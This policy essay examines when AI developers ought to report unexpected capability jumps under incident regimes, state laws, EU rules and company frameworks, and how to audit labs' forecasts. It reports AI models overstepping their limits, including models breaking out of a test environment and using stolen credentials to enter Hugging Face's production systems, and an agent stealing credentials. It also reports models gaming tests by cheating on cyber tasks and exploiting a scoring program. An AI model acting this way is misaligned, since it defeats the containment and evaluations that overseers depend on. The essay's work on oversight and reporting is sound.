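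The safety-case rule relies on an argument the developer has already written. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Each claim in the argument has its own evidence, so after a surprising score staff can check whether any claim now has less support. Unexpected skill at writing poetry, for example, would probably not affect any of the claims.

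Under the decision rule, staff report a result if the developer would have given different people access, kept the parameters on different servers or run the test sooner had it known the score earlier. This rule most closely matches the argument that a surprise is a near-miss when safeguards rested on a wrong assumption. It also works during training, when a developer may not have a safety case.

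However, the people who answer the question are often those who made the decision, and they can always say they would have done the same. A developer so careless that no score would change its plans would have nothing to report. Staff can reduce the problem by writing down beforehand which results would change their plans, for example that they won't open the model to the whole company if it solves more than 100 exercises.

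### Ortega's incident regime

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, adapts the safety-case rule to American law. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no national security risk in public use. The developer would support this broad claim with narrower ones, for instance that its model cannot help a technically trained person without security expertise to find and exploit software flaws. As evidence, it might cite an experiment in which novices who use the model do no better than novices who work alone.

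An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". The developer must notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours of discovering the incident at the latest. The first notice can be a short form describing what happened, its effects and the developer's response. The agency would coordinate any emergency response and could investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's documents. It would try to find out whether the developer had overlooked a whole class of threat or had known about the threat and failed to stop it, which is close to Lanir's distinction between fundamental and situational surprise. The agency could also require developers to change their safety procedures.

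Ortega prefers this to the OECD's test for a serious hazard, which is whether an event "could plausibly lead to" certain harms. A developer might learn, for example, that somebody will use its model to amplify an attack on a water treatment plant's network. The staff on duty may not include anyone who knows about water systems, and they might not be able to judge within a few hours which harms are plausible. A developer that has written a national security case has already done much of that thinking, although Ortega accepts that some events will still be hard to classify.

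The proposal has precedents in other industries. American laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. In 2024 a nuclear operator notified the NRC because a plant's secondary containment, which helps to keep radiation in if the core melts down, had been out of action for eight hours, though nothing suggested that a meltdown was likely. A claim about what a model can't do is a similar barrier if the developer has left out other safeguards because of it.

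Ortega admits that his definition encourages developers to make as few claims as possible, since an event could weaken any claim they make. He suggests that a government body could review the cases before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and that the list of threats is comprehensive. If somebody used the model to spread malware, the event would weaken those claims even if the case had never mentioned malware. Broad claims solve the problem for obvious misuse but work less well for a surprising test score, because it is hard to say how much a few extra points weaken a claim like "no unacceptable risk".

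He also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. Suppose a developer is 98 percent sure that its model can't break into a well-defended network unaided. The model then gets a high score on a hacking test, one that is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds that the claim is false rise from 2:98 to 6:98, so the developer is now about 94 percent sure. On a literal reading, the score has weakened the claim, and the developer must report it within 24 hours. But almost any good score would also weaken the claim, though by less. To make the rule workable, the developer could state its confidence in each claim and a level, such as 95 percent, below which it must report.

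The largest gap for capability surprises is that the proposal covers only publicly released models, while developers get many of their surprises before release. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too. As the proposal stands, the unexpected result of 124 solved exercises would not count as an incident, because the company hadn't released the model and so had no case for the result to weaken.

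### Seven hard cases

The table applies the four rules to seven cases. The safety-case column assumes that the developer has written a safety case, whether or not it has released the model.

| Case | Outside the interval | Dangerous domain | Weakens a safety claim | Would have changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large jump that staff predicted | No | No | No, if the case allows for it | No |
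| A small unforecast gain in hacking that crosses a threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the safeguards weren't ready |
| An unexpected talent for poetry | Yes | No | No | No |
| A coding gain that later proves to be a hacking gain | Yes, at once | Only after a hacking test | Only after a hacking test | Only after a hacking test |
| A dangerous ability that outsiders find months after release | Not if nobody forecast it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer would have restricted the release |
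| A hacking score inflated by leaked questions | Yes, until corrected | Yes, until corrected | Perhaps, until corrected | Not once corrected |
| An agent that acts without authorisation, using known abilities | No | No | Yes, if the case says that it will stay within its permissions | Perhaps, but not because of a capability |

None of the rules requires labs to report a large jump that they predicted, although the jump may still cross a capability threshold and call for stronger safeguards.

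The small gain shows why the size of a surprise is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose the last model solved 85 of the 200 exercises, the forecast for the new one is 86 with an interval of 74 to 98, and it solves 103 when the threshold is 100. Under the log-odds method with a normal curve, a score of 103 or more had about a 1 in 100 chance. A developer that logged only results with a chance of 1 in 1,000 or less would ignore this one, although the developer's claim that the model is below the threshold now looks false. The safety-case rule covers the result wherever the developer sets the statistical bar.

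For the poetry result, only the interval rule requires a report. A developer that wants to improve its forecasts should log the result, but doesn't need to report it outside the company.

The coding gain is the hardest case. Claude Mythos Preview is a real example of a model that gained hacking skills through general improvements in coding. Three of the four rules give the wrong answer on the day of the coding result, because nobody has tested the model's hacking yet. To fix this, a surprise in one ability should trigger tests of the dangerous abilities that depend on it. A developer could require a hacking test within a week of any unexpected jump in coding, and restrict access to the model until the result is in. The developer should also date the surprise from the coding score, because dating it from the hacking test would understate how long the model was exposed.

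When outsiders find an ability, the developer can't apply any rule until it hears about the finding. Ortega leaves open how actively developers should search for such cases. Automated monitoring won't find them all. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. A developer therefore needs a way for users and researchers to report what they find, and someone to compare those reports with the safety case.

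Leaked test questions are a problem for any rule with a short reporting deadline. A developer with 24 hours to notify the government might report a hacking score, write fresh exercises, and discover a week later that the model is no better than expected. Some retractions are acceptable in exchange for early warning, but many would teach officials to ignore the notices, a risk that an internal log avoids.

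The case of the agent that acts without authorisation resembles one from July 2026. OpenAI had asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, to solve a hacking challenge before release. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, the models broke out of their test environment to look for the answers, and used stolen credentials and software flaws to get into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That is an incident whether or not anyone had underestimated the models. A rule about capability surprises shouldn't be the only way to report it, since a model with familiar skills could do the same if it ignored the limits set for it.

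The incident may also have involved a capability surprise, if OpenAI's staff hadn't expected the models to be able to break out. The two questions need separate answers, because better containment would not correct a bad forecast. Attempts to exceed limits are common. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Developers could forecast the rate of such attempts as they forecast a score, and the interval rule could then catch an unexpected rise.

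### State laws in California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
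2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful supervision.

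Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the other concerns deception. A model that unexpectedly solves 124 hacking exercises has caused no harm and deceived no one, so the developer has no incident to report, even if the score proves that the model could cause a catastrophe. It isn't clear that SB 53 covers the Hugging Face breach either, though the head of Anthropic's red team called it "the first true AI safety incident". Axios mentions no deaths or injuries, so the breach would have to count as deception. Lawyers could dispute whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely escaped, and whether a hacking challenge is a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

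The law's findings state that reporting lets the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but the law's definition of an incident doesn't mention capabilities. The advice behind the law may explain the gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended reporting systems as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. It also argued that policymakers should use predictions and simulations as evidence, as well as observed harms. A record of failed forecasts would be useful evidence of that kind.

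SB 53 does give the state some information about abilities. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Officials would therefore probably learn in time that the model was very good at hacking, but the law doesn't require the developer to report that it had expected 60 and got 124.

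A surprise can also affect what a developer may say in public. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception might cover a company that called its model incapable of serious cyberattacks before it saw the unexpected score. Repeating the statement afterwards would be much harder to defend.

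New York has adopted the same four kinds of incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot delay its report by prolonging its evaluation, as a nuclear plant can under the NRC's rule. Large developers must also send New York quarterly summaries about internal use, unless the office agrees to another schedule.

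According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. But California's law, unlike the RAISE Act, protects employees who report dangers. For capability surprises, that protection may matter more than larger fines, because an employee who knows both the forecast and the score may be the only person willing to tell anyone outside the company.

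New York's earlier text came somewhat closer to covering near-misses. According to the National Law Review, its list of safety incidents included critical failures of technical or administrative controls and unauthorised use of a model. If a developer had given its staff access to a model under security designed for a much weaker one, someone could have argued that an administrative control had failed, though the developer could have replied that every control had worked as designed. The final version drops control failures from the list, so that argument is no longer available.

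### European rules

Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition mainly covers harm that has happened and leaves out near-misses. Article 73, which applies to high-risk systems, allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A surprising test score is not a serious incident under either duty.

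The Code of Practice comes closer, because its signatories write reports on their models for the AI Office. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI will reconsider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must revise a report if post-training changes the model's capabilities, or if new integrations increase the risk. A developer that fine-tuned a released model and found an unexpected ability would therefore have to report it to the AI Office.

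A change from the last report triggers the revision, so the developer would have to revise its report even if staff had correctly forecast the effect of the fine-tuning. If the surprise comes before the developer has written its first report, it can simply describe the model as it is. The AI Office could also compare later reports with signatories' estimated dates for reaching higher risk tiers, but most surprises would be too small to show up in that comparison.

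Labs outside Europe and the United States may have nobody to report to. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to the end of August to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 30 percent, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

### Company frameworks and safety cases before training

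OpenAI's internal plan for AI safety incidents covers more than the laws require. Staff assess each potential incident, rate its severity and look for the root cause. They then check whether a law requires an external report, or whether it would be advisable to tell somebody anyway. The plan lists ways OpenAI might detect an incident, including automated monitoring, employee reports, user complaints and press inquiries. It doesn't list unexpected test results. An employee could report an unexpectedly high score, but would first have to think of it as a potential incident.

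Another part of OpenAI's framework could support a rule about surprises. OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. This is a sensible precaution, but no later high score can contradict a lower bound, so the company would also need to record the highest level of ability its safeguards are designed to handle.

OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might make that justification fail. If one condition were "the model solves more than 100 of the 200 exercises", staff could apply the safety-case rule by checking the list. But under the framework, external reporting depends on the law or OpenAI's own judgement, so meeting a listed condition wouldn't automatically lead to a notice outside the company.

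OpenAI has published some surprises voluntarily. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited group of staff used a model built for very long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. This was a surprise in behaviour, and the company investigated it much as a good near-miss scheme would require. But OpenAI decided what to disclose and when, so readers can't tell how many similar episodes it has not disclosed.

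In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should make a safety case before a frontier training run, which would move the argument to an earlier stage. The company had already gone some way in that direction. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run so that it could first train and test smaller models, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

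A safety case written before a model is trained has to rely on a forecast of what training will produce, and on safeguards chosen to suit that forecast. If a checkpoint then scored far above the predicted range, the result would weaken the case while the run was still going. Such a case would close the largest gap in Ortega's regime, which starts at public release. It would also give developers a reason to forecast high, because a case that already allowed for a very capable model would be harder to weaken. That pressure would be useful if it led them to build stronger safeguards, but it would make their forecasts less accurate.

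The proposal doesn't require anyone to report a surprise. A law based on it would have to require notice when a result undermines the case, and specify who receives the notice. The prospects for a national law are unclear, but OpenAI wants one. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company that it would work with Congress on mandatory safety regulation based on capabilities, and support state laws in the meantime. Such regulation would probably depend on the level of capability a model reaches. It would cover surprises only if lawmakers also made developers submit their forecasts.

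The next table shows how each rule or proposal treats a pure capability surprise, in which a model tested on isolated machines before release scores far above the lab's forecast but deceives nobody and causes no harm.

| Rule or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Must the developer report the surprise? | Who receives the reports it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, though the ability may appear in a quarterly summary | Office of Emergency Services |
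| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, though the ability may appear in a quarterly summary | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties still to apply | No | AI Office, or national authorities for high-risk systems |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Not as an incident, but the model report must describe the ability | AI Office |
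| OpenAI's framework | Company policy | Only internally, if staff treat it as a potential incident | OpenAI's response teams |
| Ortega's regime | Proposal | No, because the model is unreleased | A US government agency |
| Safety cases before training | Proposal | Only if a law required notice of a weakened case | Nobody yet |

### Where a report should go

The four rules suit different readers, so a developer can use more than one. The interval rule works best for an internal log. Staff can enter every result outside the forecast range, including the poetry score, results below the forecast and scores that may turn out to be faulty. An entry takes a few minutes and doesn't commit anyone to a view about danger. People will also be franker about a bad forecast if they expect only colleagues to read it.

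Developers should tell an outside evaluator about surprises in dangerous domains, and about gains, such as the one in coding, that often bring dangerous skills. The evaluator should then use new exercises and its own elicitation to check whether the result is real before the developer decides what to do. A confidentiality agreement can cover the details. Anthropic has already let METR staff see forecasts for future models, so sharing them is practical.

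The evaluator needs the notice early. Axios quotes Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, as saying that outside testers used to have about five weeks with a model before its release and may now have as little as five days. In five days they could repeat a test but would struggle to investigate an unexpected ability. If the developer tells them on the day of the surprising score, they can start investigating while the rest of the testing continues.

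A government needs fewer reports, and those should cover surprises that falsify a safety claim or would have changed a safety decision, especially if the model was exposed in the meantime. Officials can use these reports in ways a company can't, such as warning other developers who may be about to reach the same ability, or telling the operators of power grids or hospitals to fix a type of flaw before attackers have similar models. Both states prescribe an incident form with four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. For a capability surprise, the form would also need the forecast and the dates of any exposure.

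Such a notice is sensitive because a thief who read that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of network would know which model to steal. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and both must protect the summaries about internal use from unauthorised access. A voluntary notice about a surprise may not be exempt, since it would not describe a critical safety incident as the laws define it. Lawmakers could encourage voluntary notices by extending the same protection to them.

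Publication is useful mainly after the developer has dealt with the problem. It lets other companies learn from the case and lets outsiders see how often a developer's expectations are wrong. Today developers publish late, if at all. After the Hugging Face breach, the security company Xbow said that seven months earlier its own agent had broken into a system, stolen credentials and explored the target's Slack workspace and cloud accounts, during a lab test in which staff had forgotten to switch on its safety controls. A prompt account might have helped other companies that were running similar tests.

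Governments will publish some totals. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to send the state legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's annual reports start in 2028 and will contain anonymised and combined information. Neither state has to count capability surprises. If they did, readers could often guess which company an anonymised surprise came from, because very few companies train models of this size.

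### A sample record

The invented record below shows how the company with the 200 exercises might have logged its surprise if it had stored the model carelessly.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record opened | 2 June, two hours after the first score. Confirmed 9 June. |
| Model and test | Finished model, before release. 200 computer-security exercises, version 3. The score is the number solved. |
| Forecast used for planning | 3 March: 60, with a 90 percent interval of 45 to 85 |
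| Latest forecast | 20 April, after a checkpoint test: 72, with a 90 percent interval of 55 to 95 |
| Test budget | Forecast assumed one attempt per exercise and up to 2 million tokens. Testers used the same. |
| Result | 124 on 2 June, and 122 in a repeat run on 3 June. The previous model solved 50. |
| Distance from forecast | About 4 standard deviations above the planning forecast, in log-odds |
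| Check for leaked questions | The model solved 24 of 40 newly written exercises, a similar rate. |
| Check of the set-up | The previous model, tested again in the same way, solved 51. |
| Check for cheating | 2 of 60 successful attempts exploited the scoring program. Corrected score: about 120. |
| Safety claim affected | "No model in use can solve more than 100 exercises." This is false. |
| Decisions affected | 12 May: staff stored the parameters on ordinary servers. 14 May: 35 engineers received access. |
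| Exposure | 12 May to 3 June, 22 days. Access logs show no copying of the parameters and no misuse. |
| Action taken | 2 June: suspended the engineers' access. 3 June: moved the parameters to secure servers. 4 June: told the outside evaluator. 9 June: sent a voluntary notice to the government and began work on stronger safeguards. |
| Probable cause | A new post-training method that neither forecast had allowed for |
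| Classification | Near-miss, because security was too weak for 22 days |
| Legal duty to report | None |

Staff opened the record before checking the score, and would have kept the entry even if the new exercises had revealed a leak. They also suspended access on the first day, even though a false alarm would have left 35 engineers without the model for a week.

The record includes the March forecast because staff had planned the model's storage and access around it. If it contained only the April forecast, nobody would see that the company failed to revisit its security when the forecast rose. Someone who took no part in the decisions of 12 and 14 May should fill in the fields about decisions and exposure.

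Each reader needs a different part of the record. The evaluator needs the exercises, the model's attempts and the test budget. The government needs the false claim, the period of exposure and the action taken. A public version, released once the safeguards are in place, could give the field, the forecast, the corrected score and the 22 days, and leave out anything that would help someone repeat the attacks.

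## What a log of surprises would show about a lab's forecasting

The sample record describes one failed prediction. After a few years a company would have many such records, and an auditor or regulator might use them to judge how far to trust the company's next forecast. These records alone can't support that judgement, because they leave out the forecasts that came true.

### Misses without hits

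A log of surprises can't show how often a lab's forecasts fail unless it also records how many forecasts the lab made. Suppose two labs each log four scores in a year that exceeded the 95th percentile of the forecast. If the first lab made 8 forecasts, half of them failed. If the second made 80, only 5 percent failed, which is the rate that well-calibrated forecasts should produce.

A log can also be empty when the forecasting is bad. Suppose each of a lab's next 20 results falls between the 60th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. None counts as a surprise, so staff log nothing. But if the forecasts were accurate and the results independent, the chance of all 20 landing in the upper half would be only about one in a million. The staff are forecasting too low every time, and if they plan safeguards around those forecasts, they will keep starting work on the safeguards too late.

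A lab therefore has to record the results it expected as well as the surprises. This adds little work, because staff already have to compare each score with its forecast to find the surprises.

### Bias, calibration and sharpness

Bias is the average of the result minus the forecast, so misses in opposite directions offset each other. A lab with ten results above its ranges and none below is biased and should raise its forecasts. A lab with five above and five below may have no bias, and should widen its ranges. If staff log only the results above the ranges, the second lab will look like a milder case of the first and may raise its forecasts instead.

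A lab's forecasts are well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 70 percent of the events it gives a 70 percent chance should occur. Forecasts are sharp if they are narrow or decisive, whatever the results. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If 5 of a lab's last 20 models crossed some threshold, a forecaster who gave each model a 25 percent chance was perfectly calibrated, but could not have told the lab which models to prepare for.

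A scoring rule combines these qualities into one number. For a yes-or-no event the usual choice is the Brier score,

B = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The forecaster who always said 25 percent has an average score of 0.19. Now suppose a colleague gave an 80 percent chance to five of the models, four of which crossed, and a 7 percent chance to the other fifteen, one of which crossed. She was also well calibrated, but her average score is 0.09 because her forecasts were sharper.

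The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70 percent chance and writes 70 percent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 percent gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. The simple error |p − o| is not proper. Under that rule, an honest 70 percent has an expected score of 0.42 and a claim of certainty has 0.30, so a lab that used it would reward its staff for exaggerating.

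### Five misses in twenty

Suppose a lab has 20 forecasts on record, and 5 results lie above the forecasts' 95th percentiles. A calibrated lab should expect one. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more is

P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0026

where the sum runs from k = 5 to 20 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k results from 20. The table gives the chance for other counts.

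| Results above the 95th percentile, out of 20 | Chance for a calibrated lab |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 64% |
| At least 2 | 26% |
| At least 3 | 7.5% |
| At least 4 | 1.6% |
| At least 5 | 0.3% |

Two misses in 20 forecasts mean very little, while five are strong evidence that the lab sets its upper bounds too low. A calibrated lab would have a 0.3 percent chance of producing such a record, though this is not the chance that this lab is calibrated. Five misses in 20 is a rate of 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the lab's true rate runs from about 9 to 49 percent, so the record gives only a rough estimate of how bad the forecasts are.

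The evidence is far weaker if all 20 results come from one model, because the errors then share causes. If the errors are normally distributed and any two have a correlation of 0.5, a calibrated lab has about a 6.5 percent chance of five or more misses, 25 times the chance with independent errors. If one cause determined all the errors completely, the lab would miss all 20 forecasts 5 percent of the time and none of them the rest of the time.

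An auditor might need one to four years to detect that a lab's forecasts are too low, if the lab produces a new model every three months. Suppose the lab's stated 95th percentiles are really its 75th, so results exceed them a quarter of the time. With 16 independent results, an auditor who flags any lab with at least three such misses has an 80 percent chance of catching this and a 4 percent chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated lab. If errors have a correlation of 0.5, 20 results from one model are worth roughly four independent ones for counting misses, so the auditor needs about four generations of models. If a shared cause explains nearly all of the error, each generation counts as one result and the auditor needs 16.

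Smaller forecasting faults take much longer to find. If the lab misses 10 percent of the time instead of 5, the auditor needs about 150 independent results, or more than 35 generations even at four results each. By then the lab will have changed its training methods many times, so its early forecasts will be poor evidence about its present ones.

A log would grow faster if it included forecasts for unreleased models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic trains and tests many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. But forecasts for versions that share most of their training data and methods will also share most of their errors.

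### The public record as a stand-in

Labs publish almost none of their internal forecasts, and OpenAI's for GPT-4 are a rare exception. The nearest substitute is the record of outsiders' public forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

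| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
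| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological change as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, results were on average 6.6 points above the forecast, and the average miss in either direction was 10 points. That is a good record for a year of very fast change, but the largest error was on Cybench, which tests hacking, the most dangerous ability on the list. Epoch AI read the reasons some respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that they had not extended the existing trend. Many also thought labs would be reluctant to report high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

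The revenue forecast failed partly because it started from an outdated figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seemed to expect revenue to grow two to three times a year, which would have reached at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. If a log records the forecaster's starting figure, a reader can separate errors in that figure from underestimates of growth.

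The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three related events at one company are too few to say much about the forecasters' skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category. A lab's own record would need a rule for tests that staff drop or replace. Otherwise staff could hide a failed forecast by dropping the test.

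Forecasters can improve. In 2023 Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting, reviewed the project that had badly underestimated the MATH score. Superforecasters in that project had also predicted that the best score on MMLU would be 57 percent in June 2022, and it was 68. Steinhardt, who ran the project, had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. In mid-2022 he registered new forecasts for the following year. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast on MATH and the 66th on MMLU, both near the middle. Two results can't establish calibration, but a lab should record percentiles like these for every test.

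The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend. Starting from one-hour tasks, models would reach 2.8-hour tasks after a year at the first rate and 5.9-hour tasks at the second.

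Counting the first figure as a failed forecast would be unfair, because the institute called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast. But a lab or government that planned its defences around an eight-month doubling time would have been too slow, and should log that assumption as a miss.

Forecasts about general AI are much harder to score. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in the spring of 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defined it as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody can check those dates for a long time. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating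 progress, and a lab could likewise use short-term benchmark questions to test the forecasters whose long-term views it relies on.

Forecasts can also be too high. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated the programming score and how much the public would worry about technology. According to Planned Obsolescence, machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 by the research group AI Impacts expected faster progress in robotics and game-playing than occurred, and slower progress in language. At the end of 2025, *AI 2027* pushed back its dates for fully automated coding by several years. A changed date doesn't yet show that the original was wrong, but a log of only surprisingly fast progress would leave out these overestimates and revisions, and make people seem to underestimate progress more consistently than they do.

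None of this measures how well labs forecast. Lab staff know the planned compute and training methods, which outsiders have to guess, so their forecasts should be more accurate. But they also have reasons to misstate or hide their forecasts that ordinary survey respondents don't have.

### Wide ranges and missing forecasts

If managers treat every miss as a failure, staff can avoid misses by widening their ranges. A proper score for ranges removes the advantage. For a range from l to u with probability α of missing, the interval score is

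S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the result outside the range)

and lower is better. For a 90 percent range α is 0.1, so each exercise outside the range costs 20 points. In the opening example, the range was 45 to 85 and the model solved 124, which gives 40 + 20 × 39 = 820. A forecaster who wrote "0 to 200" would have scored 200 on that test. But if the first forecaster keeps writing ranges of 40 and the next 19 results all fall inside them, her average over the 20 forecasts is 79, while the cautious forecaster's is still 200. Averaging over every forecast makes an honest range the better choice even after a very bad miss.

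Staff could also skip the awkward forecasts. A lab that makes no forecasts is easy to spot, but one that forecasts programming and mathematics and leaves out hacking may look diligent. To prevent this, the lab could agree with an outside party on a list of tests to forecast before training begins. If the lab skips one, the outside party could fill in a simple default, such as the last model's score plus the usual gain, and grade the lab on that. Staff who could make a better forecast than the default would then have a reason to write it down.

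Labs could turn some judgements they already make into forecasts with small changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes how Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. One question was whether the model had less than a 50 percent chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. If each person wrote down a probability, Anthropic could score all 16 answers three months later and see whose was closest. All 16 would be scored against the same outcome, so Anthropic would need many such surveys to assess calibration.

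A missing threshold causes a similar problem. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* discusses a biology exercise in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next biology threshold, but wanted to know what higher number would. If Anthropic had written down how many days it expected and how many would cross the threshold, readers could tell whether 15 was a surprise and how close it came to the threshold.

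### Good news and blame

Most people in an AI company are pleased when a model beats its forecast. The researchers who trained it have succeeded, the sales staff have a better product, and nobody has been hurt. The person best placed to log the surprise may therefore have the least reason to think anything is wrong.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) suggests that people take a near-miss as a kind of success, and so feel safer about a risk whose probability hasn't changed. In its experiments, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover when a dust storm threatened. Those who learned that earlier rovers had driven in such conditions unharmed were more willing to drive than those who didn't, although everyone knew the stated risk of failure.

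Managing a simulated rover is very different from running an AI company, and the participants had no careers at stake. But the Space Shuttle's managers reasoned in much the same way about foam strikes. A lab whose models have exceeded its hacking forecasts three times without a theft or an attack may come to feel that such surprises are harmless, when it has learned only that no one exploited those three. Staff could counter this by recording, for each surprise, what would have happened if somebody had stolen the model that week.

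Opening a record should also not be left to anyone's discretion. A program can compare each score with the registered forecast and open a record when the result falls above or below the forecast range, much as British Airways scanned its flight recorders.

Blaming forecasters for misses makes the record less useful, because a forecaster who loses standing after a miss will give vaguer forecasts or ask a colleague to write them. Rewarding accuracy can also do harm, because forecasters sometimes have influence over the result. A team that predicted 60 solved exercises might stop improving its prompts when the model reaches 65. So the people who forecast a score shouldn't run the test, and the lab should use forecast accuracy to decide how much margin its safeguards need, not to set pay.

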